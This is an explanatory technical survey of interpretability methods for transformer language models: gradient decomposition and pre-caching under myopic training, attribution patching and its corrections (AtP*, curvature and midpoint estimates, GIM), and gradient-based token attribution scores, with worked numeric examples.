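Pre-caching isn't the only way for a position to acquire a feature that its own prediction doesn't need. All positions share their weights, so a feature that the model learns because it is useful at one position may also appear at another where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues separate these possibilities by splitting the gradient around one activation, at position i and layer k. Let L(j) be the loss at position j, and let L(j)* be the same loss with a stop-gradient on the chosen activation. The three parts are

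direct = ∇L(i) − ∇L(i)*

pre-cached = Σ [∇L(j) − ∇L(j)*], over all j later than i

shared = Σ ∇L(j)*, over all j.

Each difference isolates the gradient that passes through the chosen activation. The direct part comes from the position's own prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from later positions' predictions. The shared part is the gradient that bypasses the activation. The three parts add up to the full gradient with respect to the weights.

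In the two-position example with w = 1, the gradient with respect to w has three parts. Position 1's loss has a slope of 2 at h, and h changes by 2 for each unit of w, so the direct part is 4. Position 2's loss has a slope of −6 at its output. Half of that reaches h, so the pre-cached part is −3 × 2 = −6. Position 2's own use of w gives a shared part of −6. The total is −8, so an ordinary gradient step raises w, although the direct part alone would lower it.

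Later losses can also contribute to the "shared" part of the gradient. If a later loss trains position 20 to prepare something, that gradient counts as pre-cached when the split is around position 20, but as shared when the split is around position 30. The split describes how one activation came to hold a feature, and it can't measure total pre-caching in a model.

### Features that the next prediction doesn't need

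Rofin and colleagues tested the split on two small tasks. In both, the model first sees ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, it then has to produce the most frequent token. In Conditioned Majority, it has to produce the token that most often followed "A". The second task takes two steps, much like an induction head. One layer marks each position that follows an "A", and the next layer collects the tokens at the marked positions. The mark doesn't help the model predict the random tokens themselves, because nothing can predict them.

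Rofin and colleagues removed weight sharing between the two phases by giving the model one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The table shows accuracy on the first token of the answer.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

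One attention layer is enough for Majority, so blocking the later losses does little harm. In Conditioned Majority, blocking them stops the model from learning the two-layer solution, and sharing can't make up for this. The myopic models still reach an accuracy of 0.76, well above the one in three expected from guessing, so they must have found a partial shortcut.

Othello, a board game in which each move can flip some of the opponent's pieces, provides a richer test. Models that learn to predict legal moves from a list of earlier moves also develop an internal representation of the board. For some occupied squares, flipping the piece would not change which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues found that linear probes recover the state of these squares less accurately than that of the others, but better than chance.

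To find out where the features came from, they trained the model twice. The first run provided the finished model and the probes. The second run repeated the first exactly, with the same starting weights and data order. At each step of the second run, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final value. For Adam, they kept a separate running average for each part but used the same divisors for all three, so the parts still add up to the actual update. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals over training.

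| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part is clearly positive only for squares that affect the next move, which explains why the model represents those squares better. For the other squares, the pre-cached part is positive but small, and the shared part is probably several times larger. Finding a feature that the next prediction doesn't need is therefore weak evidence of pre-caching at that position. These figures come from one model and the 16 central squares, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as noisy.

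### What the first steps of training teach

Early in training, the gradient from a later loss is spread almost evenly over the tokens before it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) works out what a model learns from this evenly spread gradient. The paper studies a transformer with attention but no MLPs, whose weights start at or near zero, so its attention is uniform at first.

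If all the weights start at exactly zero, the matrices begin to learn in a fixed order. On the first step, no gradient can pass back through an output matrix of zeros, so only that matrix changes, learning which token tends to follow which. On the second step, gradient reaches the value matrices. The query and key weights start to change on the third step, because where the model attends makes no difference to the output while the value matrices are zero.

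The value matrices learn from a statistic that links a predicted token i with an earlier token j:

Φ(i, j) = average over k of (1/k) Σ P(token k + 1 is i and token m is j), with m from 1 to k,

minus a constant for each j. In "The cat sat down", the loss for "down" gives a third of the credit each to "The", "cat" and "sat", whether or not they helped. Over a large collection of texts, the constant removes what a common word like "the" has on average with every prediction, and more specific associations remain. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, the words most associated with "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "boat". The leading term of each value matrix combines Φ with the statistics of which token follows which.

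Im and colleagues checked this on a three-layer model of the same kind. With a small learning rate, the learned weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the predicted ones throughout 100 passes over the data, or about 3,200 steps. The theorem guarantees a close match for only about five steps at these settings. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 at the end of training, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

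Removing the predicted component from a single value matrix of that second model raised the loss from 5.35 to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss to 5.36 at most. The model therefore relied on something its value matrices had learned from evenly spread credit, although with a loss of 5.35 it was still a weak model. In Pythia-1.4B, which also has MLPs, the relations between tokens closely matched the theory early in training and then diverged from it, starting in the earlier layers.

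### Why the two myopia gaps differ

The larger of the two gaps comes from small models that Rofin and colleagues trained on TinyStories. Over ten runs, the loss averaged 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 that corresponds to more than double the perplexity.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO | TinyStories |
| Length of text | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
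| Model | 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector | 4 layers, 128 numbers per vector |
| Training steps | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Where the gradient stops | before the key and value matrices | after the key and value matrices |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Rofin and colleagues present their method as the one Wu and colleagues proposed, but the two block the gradient at different points. For one head and the loss at target position T, the gradient of the value matrix is

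Σ a(T, s) x(s)ᵀ g, over all s up to T,

where x(s) is the vector at position s and g the backward vector at the head's output. Wu and colleagues put the stop-gradient on the earlier vectors x(s) and then apply the value matrix, so the matrix still receives this whole sum. They count it as gradient of the attending position. Rofin and colleagues compute the keys and values first and then block the gradient at all of them except T's own. Only one term is left, a(T, T) x(T)ᵀ g, and the key matrix loses its terms for earlier positions in the same way.

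With uniform attention, the remaining term has a weight of 1/k at position k, which averages about 7% over a text of 64 tokens. In the analysis by Im and colleagues, the other 93% is the gradient from which the value matrices learn which words occur together. Besides preventing pre-caching, the stricter blocking therefore stops the key and value matrices from learning how to make earlier tokens readable. The model can still use earlier tokens to some extent, because the queries learn normally and the value matrix learns from each position's attention to itself.

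Model size probably doesn't explain the difference if the Pythia trend extends to smaller models, because the smaller model should then have the smaller gap. But the trend may not hold for very small models, which can do little computation at each position and might gain more from spreading it over several.

The data could matter too, because children's stories keep returning to the same characters and objects, so context may be more useful in them. Rofin and colleagues don't report the loss of a model without access to the past, so their gap can't be expressed as a share of the benefit from context. Their training was also short, and if a myopic model learns more slowly, it would look worse after 1,000 steps than after 9,000.

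Where the gradient is blocked seems the most likely main cause of the difference, because the blocking can remove gradient that any model needs to use its context. Training one model on one dataset with both kinds of blocking would settle the question, but neither study did this. For now, 0.12 is the better estimate of what a small language model loses without pre-caching. The 0.76 is also not enough to support Rofin and colleagues' conclusion that coherent text requires pre-caching.

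They also measured individual features in the same models. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well with and without myopic training, and the direct part of the gradient influenced these features more than the pre-cached part did. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token lay. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached part influenced this feature more than the direct part did.

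### Pre-cached features in a larger model

Retraining a large model to trace its features would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an indirect measure for Gemma 2 2B. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They removed one feature at one token and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the next ten tokens or so. Q is the total change in the later predictions divided by the change in the immediate one. A high Q suggests that the gradient from later losses matters more for the feature than the gradient from the loss at its own position.

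Features related to code dominate both ends of the scale. The highest value, about 13,700, belongs to a feature for class and method definitions, and the lowest, 0.002, to one for web code that refers to scripts and stylesheets. Rofin and colleagues take this as a sign that formal text in particular requires pre-caching. But Q is a ratio, so it also becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain from the context, and removing a feature just before one of them hardly changes the immediate prediction. Q also describes only the finished model, not the gradient that produced the feature during training.

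If pre-caching were why activations contain information about future tokens, features with a high Q should be the most useful for predicting those tokens. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict from a single activation the token up to five places further ahead, and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on most. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance. The features that help predict future tokens tend to be the ones that act on the next token, as expected under the breadcrumbs explanation.

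This makes sense if a pre-cached feature is an input to later computation rather than a prediction of its result. In the sine task, the stored value of sin(10x(n)) isn't enough to determine any later output, because each output depends on ten such values. The stored value would therefore be of little use to a linear map that takes only one position as input, even though later positions need it.

The negative correlation is still weaker evidence than Rofin and colleagues suggest, because Q is a ratio. A feature that strongly affects both the next token and later ones gets a low Q, even if later losses substantially shaped it. The result also comes from one layer of one model and may differ on other tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before a model's first output token contains about the rest of the output. For text generated from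 a formal grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. In path-finding problems, where a good first step depends on the destination, the computation also contained a comparatively large amount of information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one.

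## Attribution patching: estimating causal effects from one backward pass

Rofin and colleagues removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed. This measures causal effects directly, but it requires at least one new run of the model for every feature and position. Attribution patching estimates the effects of a very large number of such interventions from a single backward pass. The most important components usually rank near the top by estimated effect, but an individual estimate can be several times too large or too small.

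### Replacing one activation at a time

Activation patching compares two prompts with different answers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a second prompt that does the same for Beijing. They run the model on the first prompt, replace one activation with its value from the second, and let the rest of the model compute as usual. If n is the activation on the first prompt and n′ its value on the second, then

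effect of n = loss with n′ in place of n − original loss.

The loss is for a single prediction, here "Spain". If it rises sharply, the model relied on this activation to get from Barcelona to Spain.

The patched activation can be as small as one MLP neuron's output at one position, and each needs its own forward pass. A 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind model, produces 2.7 billion of these neuron activations. At 100 forward passes per second, testing them all would take about ten months for one pair of prompts.

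### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching replaces these extra runs with the estimated effect from the first section, the gradient times the change in the activation. With δ for the backward vector at n,

estimated effect = δ · (n′ − n).

The forward pass on the first prompt gives every n, the forward pass on the second gives every n′, and a backward pass on the first gives every δ. These three passes are enough to score every component at every position, using one dot product per score.

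Because of the causal mask, all activations before the word "Barcelona" are the same in both prompts, so patching them has no effect, however large their gradients are.

Some metrics also make the method useless. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that every estimate is zero if the metric is the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones. This divergence is zero without a patch and can never be negative, so the original run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The paper instead uses metrics such as the difference between the logits of two answers.

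Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the size of their attribution patching estimates, then patch the top candidates directly. Overestimating a component only wastes one forward pass, but if the method underestimates one, they may never test it. They identify two common causes of these underestimates.

### Saturated attention

The first cause is saturation. Suppose a head gives 98% of its attention to token 1, and patching the key of token 2 raises token 2's attention score by ln 100, or about 4.6.

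| Token | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.604 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Head's output y | | 1.015 | 2.201 |

Let the loss be linear in y with a slope of g = −0.5. The output rises by 1.186, so the loss falls by 0.593. For the estimate, we need the gradient at token 2's score, which is a(v − y)g, as derived earlier for the key path:

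0.015 × (3 − 1.015) × (−0.5) = −0.0149.

Multiplying this by 4.6 gives −0.069, less than an eighth of the true effect. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient there can't reflect the steep part that the patch moves into.

If we swap the two prompts, the gradient overestimates the change in loss instead. When we start from the weights in the last column and lower the score by ln 100, the estimated rise in loss is 1.110, nearly twice the true rise of 0.593.

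AtP\*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. It multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient at that weight, which is gv:

(−0.586)(−0.5) + (0.589)(−1.5) + (−0.003)(1) = −0.593.

This equals the true effect because the toy loss is linear in y. In a real model, the later layers still introduce some error.

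When one key's score changes, the attention weights of all other tokens change by the same factor, so a short formula gives the new weights without the slow step of recomputing the full softmax for every key. For all queries and keys together, the repair takes less compute than two forward passes.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component affects the prediction directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through the later layers that read its output. When these effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can reduce the estimated total effect to nearly zero.

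Suppose a patch raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through one later layer, so the true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

The second repair in AtP\*, called GradDrop, runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's attention and MLP. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the total of 1.10 by 11 instead of 12, because the component's own layer always contributes zero. The result, 0.10, equals the true effect only by coincidence, since GradDrop is only meant to keep such components from dropping far down the ranking.

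In Pythia-12B, GradDrop made the largest difference for three neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct effect. The median ratio of direct to total effect, among neurons with a direct effect, was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

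### How well AtP\* finds important components

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, including patching components in random order, in random subsets and in fixed blocks. AtP\* found important components that plain attribution patching missed. For attention, most of this improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

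Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text, so it doesn't need carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less over a large set of prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to affect different components in different prompts.

The direction of the patch also mattered in indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. AtP\* did noticeably worse when Kramár and colleagues inserted activations from the original prompt into the altered one instead of the reverse, and they have no satisfactory explanation. The swapped example above shows that direction can change the error a lot, although saturation may not be the cause here.

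These experiments test whether the ranking is right, not whether the estimated effects are the right size. Because a good ranking can still miss an important component, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low, and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect among them. They expect attribution patching to work better for small components, such as neurons and heads, than for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

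### Poor estimates can still find a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. To find circuits, Syed and colleagues apply attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry an earlier component's output to a later component's input. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output times the gradient at the later component's input. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

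In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the scores fitted the true effects poorly, with an R² of 0.27. Syed and colleagues take the fitted line's slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two, but the slope doesn't show this, because the weak correlation alone could produce it. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and if two sets of scores have the same spread, the slope of the fitted line equals their correlation, so we would expect a slope of about 0.52 even if EAP overestimated as often as it underestimated. Syed and colleagues did find overestimates for a few outlying edges, where the metric levelled off as the activation approached its new value.

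Despite this poor fit, EAP was better on two of three tasks than ACDC, a much slower method based on activation patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had previously worked out by hand.

Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the others. Suppose three of ten edges form a circuit. Their true effects are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, but their estimated effects are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4. The other seven edges have true and estimated effects of zero. R² is only 0.07, yet any cutoff between 0 and 0.3 recovers the circuit exactly. The real scores for the IOI task show a similar separation, with only six edges outside the known circuit scoring beyond ±0.25.

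R² compares the scores with measured effects, while the circuit test compares them with circuits that researchers had identified, which Syed and colleagues describe as imperfect. Their results improved further when they ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, which again suggests filtering with the gradient first and then testing the remaining edges directly.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the expansion. With Δ for the change n′ − n and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation,

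effect ≈ δ · Δ + ½ Δ · HΔ.

In the one-weight model from the first section, the estimated change in loss when x moved from 3 to 6 was −48, while the true change was −12. The second derivative of the loss with respect to x is 8, so the correction is ½ × 8 × 3² = 36, which brings the estimate to −12. The corrected estimate is exact because the loss is quadratic in x.

Differentiating δ · Δ in a second backward pass gives HΔ without writing out the full Hessian. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path from n to n′ into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. Under their smoothness assumption, the error bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

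They tested the correction on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task, six of which are in the table. Each error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to produce a number larger than a number in the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
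|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, by about 5% to 92%. In the exception, Pythia-410M on IOI, the error doubled because the change was too large for a single quadratic step.

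On factual recall, the error stayed high, and curvature is probably not the reason. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many points between n and n′, levels off at almost the same error as the five-step correction. In Gemma-2-2B, it left 40.6% with ten steps, while the correction left 40.7%. With enough steps, both methods should give the true effect, because the slopes along the path add up to the change in the loss. A mismatch in the evaluation is a more likely cause of the remaining error. For example, the estimate and the reference patch may not change exactly the same activations.

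#### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinear function at the patched component. In three model families, the second derivative of the output through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function alone. The two derivatives were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and a correction based on the activation function gave errors above 750%.

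This comparison puts the local correction at a disadvantage because the paper's local formula gives it the wrong scale. By the chain rule, the activation function contributes its second derivative times the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, but the formula leaves out that slope.

In another of the paper's results, the correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% when Zhang and Wang patched neurons before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% when they patched them after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so most of the curvature that the correction can remove seems to come from the activation function. The argument is more convincing for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream linearly and only later steps can add curvature. It also isn't evidence against the softmax repair in AtP\*, which recomputes the function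 instead of approximating its curvature.

#### Detecting unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang use the same second-order term to identify unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, so a higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the saturated attention example, the score is 2.2, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3.

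In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those whose estimate was off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components did, compared with 16% of all components. The score is therefore more useful for identifying estimates to trust than for identifying wrong ones.

In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 flags the estimate, and the correction moves the head up to 12th. This was the only head missing from the uncorrected top 20, and the corrected top 20 contains the same heads as the top 20 from activation patching.

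The correction's practical benefit is doubtful, however. Attribution patching covers all heads with one backward pass, but the correction needs another backward pass for each head, because each has its own Δ. Patching a head directly is exact and needs less compute, since it takes a single forward pass. The reliability score also needs a backward pass for each head, and computing it already yields the correction. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged heads in GPT-2 brings 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, but by their definition, scoring every head would take as much compute as correcting every head. They compare their method's compute mainly with that of integrated gradients, which would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. Direct patching is the more relevant alternative for a researcher who wants to check a short list of heads.

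A newer method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the remaining estimates. This avoids computing a separate correction for each component.

### The gradient halfway between two activations

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) removes the second-order error more simply, by taking the gradient halfway between n and n′ instead of at n. This requires no second derivative. In the one-weight model, the midpoint between x = 3 and x = 6 is 4.5, where the gradient is −4. Multiplying this gradient by the change of 3 gives exactly −12.

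n and n′ are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so the second-order term of an expansion around the midpoint is the same at both. It cancels in the difference, which leaves a third-order error. The table applies the methods so far to the saturated attention example.

| Method | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start (attribution patching) | −0.069 |
| One-step curvature correction | −0.222 |
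| Gradient at the midpoint | −0.532 |
| Five-step curvature correction | −0.598 |
| Recomputed softmax | −0.593 |
| True effect | −0.593 |

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, patching the whole residual vector at one position and layer. The midpoint gradient's estimate was closer to the true effect than the usual gradient's at 79% to 86% of locations, depending on the model. Typical midpoint estimates were 1% to 3% above the true effect. These figures compare averages over a task's prompt pairs, so errors for individual pairs could be larger.

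The midpoint gradient is mainly useful for checking how well a linear estimate describes a model. It doesn't replace attribution patching, because every location has its own midpoint and needs its own forward and backward pass.

Averaging the gradients from both prompts takes less compute, because it needs only one more backward pass for all components. In the attention example, the two directions give estimates of −0.069 and −1.110, and their average of −0.589 is very close to the true change. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the leading error of this average is twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. The signs differed in 880 of 882 cases across thirteen models.

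This result holds only where the patched state determines the whole output, as the final vector at the target position does. For most other states, the average may be less accurate because the second prompt's gradient comes from a run in which the other activations also differ.

### When attention scores compensate for each other

In a saturated head, the gradient incorrectly estimates the effect that activation patching would measure. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) examines cases where the two methods agree but both miss an important component.

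Suppose a head splits its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2, which both have a value of 1, and gives none to token 3, which has a value of 0. The output is 1. Removing either token 1 or token 2 from the softmax has no effect on the output, because the other token takes over its weight. The score gradients of these two tokens are also zero, because each value equals the output. But if we remove both, token 3 gets all the attention and the output falls to 0.

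Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found cases in every input they examined, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets. These counts depend on how similar two values must be to qualify.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), estimates what would happen if several components changed together. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

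- It divides the attention scores by 2 before computing the softmax derivative, which spreads attention more evenly. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 in the example, a(v − y) for token 1 rises from 0.005 to 0.031.
- It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, so that the remaining components don't appear to grow when one shrinks.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations that depend on the same input, such as a query and a key.

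Edin and colleagues illustrate the last change with a query of 4x and a key of 5x. At x = 3, their product is 180. Setting x to zero removes all 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, so halving the gradient gives the right answer. For a small change in x, the ordinary gradient is accurate, so halving it underestimates the effect by a factor of two. They acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects the query and the key to different degrees.

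#### Circuit benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits by keeping only the selected edges and replacing the activations on all others with values from a second prompt. Its performance ratio measures how much of the model's performance the circuit retains, combined over circuits of different sizes. Edin and colleagues report the following averages over four models and several tasks:

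| Method | Performance ratio |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

A ratio above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model, because they leave out edges that work against the answer. GIM seems particularly good at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for behaving like the full model, it did about as well as EAP with integrated gradients, so the high ratio is not evidence that GIM describes the model's normal behaviour better. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly point out that patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it, if the rest has the opposite effect.

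The benchmark also doesn't measure how accurately a method estimates each edge's effect. Exact activation patching of individual edges scored 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2, slightly above GIM's 2.24. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it scored only 1.21, while GIM scored 2.02. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, patching scored 0.85 and GIM scored 2.47. Knowing each edge's separate effect exactly isn't enough to choose a good set of edges, because the benchmark removes many at once.

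This explains why GIM does poorly when Zhang and Wang test it on individual heads. It was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. Attribution patching and AtP\* are better for predicting the effect of patching one head, while GIM is better suited to choosing edges for a circuit. Relevance patching (RelP) also changes the rule for the backward pass. Zhang and Wang cite it as an improvement for circuit discovery but leave it out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

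### How concentrated the true effects are

Direct patching on short prompts often finds large effects at only a few positions in a layer. In one of the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz study, two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing all positions of any one layer with their values from the other review changes the answer exactly as much as replacing the whole prompt, so the effect of patching a single position can be measured as a share of this total. At layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either of the two words alone produces about half of the total effect. At layer 10, patching the verb produces only 9%, because the model has already moved much of the information towards the last word.

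The effects of different positions don't have to add up to 100%. In Pythia-410M, patching both words together gave 120% of the total effect at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15. The other positions must have reduced the effect, so "two tokens carry 90% of the effect" has no clear meaning without a rule for negative contributions. Totals across layers are also hard to interpret, because they count the same information again at every layer it passes through.

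Patching has no measurable positive effect at many locations. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that the change in the prompt could reach. At at least 4,300 of them, patching the state had no significant positive effect, even when they patched the region together with another one. For nine in ten of these, the upper confidence limit on the effect was below 1.3% of the total effect.

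There is less evidence on individual neurons and heads. Kramár and colleagues plot the true effects on scales that span several powers of ten, so the effects vary widely, but they don't report what share of the total comes from the largest ones. Patching one component at a time can also make effects look more concentrated than they are, because components that can replace one another all appear unimportant.

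Patching effects are concentrated at a few positions partly because of the choice of prompts. When two prompts differ in only one or two words, most of the other activations may barely change, so patching them can't have much effect, although the gradient there can still be large. Small patching effects at most positions therefore don't show that the gradient there is close to zero.

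## Scoring the tokens of a prompt by gradient

Gradient-based token scores estimate which words of a prompt led to the model's answer. The method takes the gradient of the answer's logit or log-probability with respect to each token's embedding and reduces that vector to one number. It needs only the prompt and the answer, whereas attribution patching takes its new activations from a second prompt, and people studying a single prompt usually don't have one. The scores take little compute and often identify words that matter, but on some tests they do no better than chance.

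### Three ways to get one number

The simplest score is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector at a token's embedding. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that adds up the absolute values of the vector's entries. The norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the token made the answer more or less likely.

Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Apart from its sign, it equals the attribution patching estimate for replacing the embedding with zeros, so it has the same errors when the output is far from linear.

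Integrated gradients reduces these errors by averaging the gradient along a path. It scales the whole input up from a baseline, such as all zeros, to its real value. With x for the whole input, x(i) for the embedding of token i and a baseline of zero,

score of token i = x(i) · (average of the gradient at αx for token i, with α from 0 to 1).

These scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. By the chain rule, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum over all tokens of x(i) times the gradient at αx. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both the total change in the output and the sum of the scores. In practice, researchers use 16 or 20 steps along the path, so the sum of the scores only approximately equals the change in the output.

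For example, suppose two tokens have one-number embeddings x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2, and the output is 8x₁ + x₂² = 8.

| Token | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Sum | | 12 | 8 |

The gradient norm ranks token 1 first, gradient times input ranks token 2 first, and integrated gradients gives a tie. Setting either embedding to zero lowers the output by 4, so the tie is correct. Gradient times input overestimates token 2 because it uses the slope at the token's actual embedding, and the slope is smaller along most of the path from zero to that embedding.

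The result also depends on the baseline. If token 2 starts from 1 instead of 0, its integrated-gradients score falls to 3, and token 1 ranks first. No embedding stands for "no word", so every choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the end-of-text token as the baseline.

### Embeddings and middle layers

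At the embedding, each position contains information only about its own token. By a middle layer, attention has added information from earlier tokens, so a score computed there applies to the position rather than to its token.

Suppose a layer adds twice the first token's vector to the second token's vector, and the output is three times the second position's new vector. If both embeddings are 1, the second position's vector becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the output is 9. Gradient times input at the embeddings gives the first token a score of 6 and the second a score of 3. After the layer, it gives the first position 0 and the second 9. Both sets of scores add up to the output, but only the scores at the embeddings show that the first token mattered more.

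Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a token score called Grad-ELLM. For each head, it multiplies the gradient at the attention output by each token's value vector and by a weight based on how well the token's key matches the query. It then sets negative results to zero and sums over several layers. The score follows the gradient through the values but not through the keys.

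In a film review containing the phrase "very little positive", Grad-ELLM highlights all three words, while other methods tend to highlight "positive" or words near it. A highlight on the full phrase is easier to interpret, but by a middle layer the position of "positive" may already encode the "very little" before it, so a highlight on that position alone could reflect the whole phrase.

### Adding up scores for a long answer

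A long answer consists of many predictions, each with its own gradient. The gradient of the summed loss is the sum of these gradients, so scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients also add up across the answer. Gradient norms don't add up this way, because the gradients can cancel.

The sum shows which prompt tokens made the answer as a whole more likely. It is less useful for tracing where a final result came from. Suppose a model solves a word problem by writing "3 + 4 = 7" and then "7 × 2 = 14". The gradient of "14" reaches the embedding of the generated "7" and ends there, because the model selected that token from its predicted probabilities and the selection has no derivative. Some gradient still reaches the 3 and the 4 in the prompt through attention, but it leaves out the effect they had on "14" by influencing which number the model wrote down.

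Walker and Ewetz note that existing methods discard the scores of generated tokens and add up the rest. Their method, CAGE, keeps those scores. For each generated token, it scores every earlier token, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to one. It then multiplies the scores along each route back to a prompt token and adds up the products.

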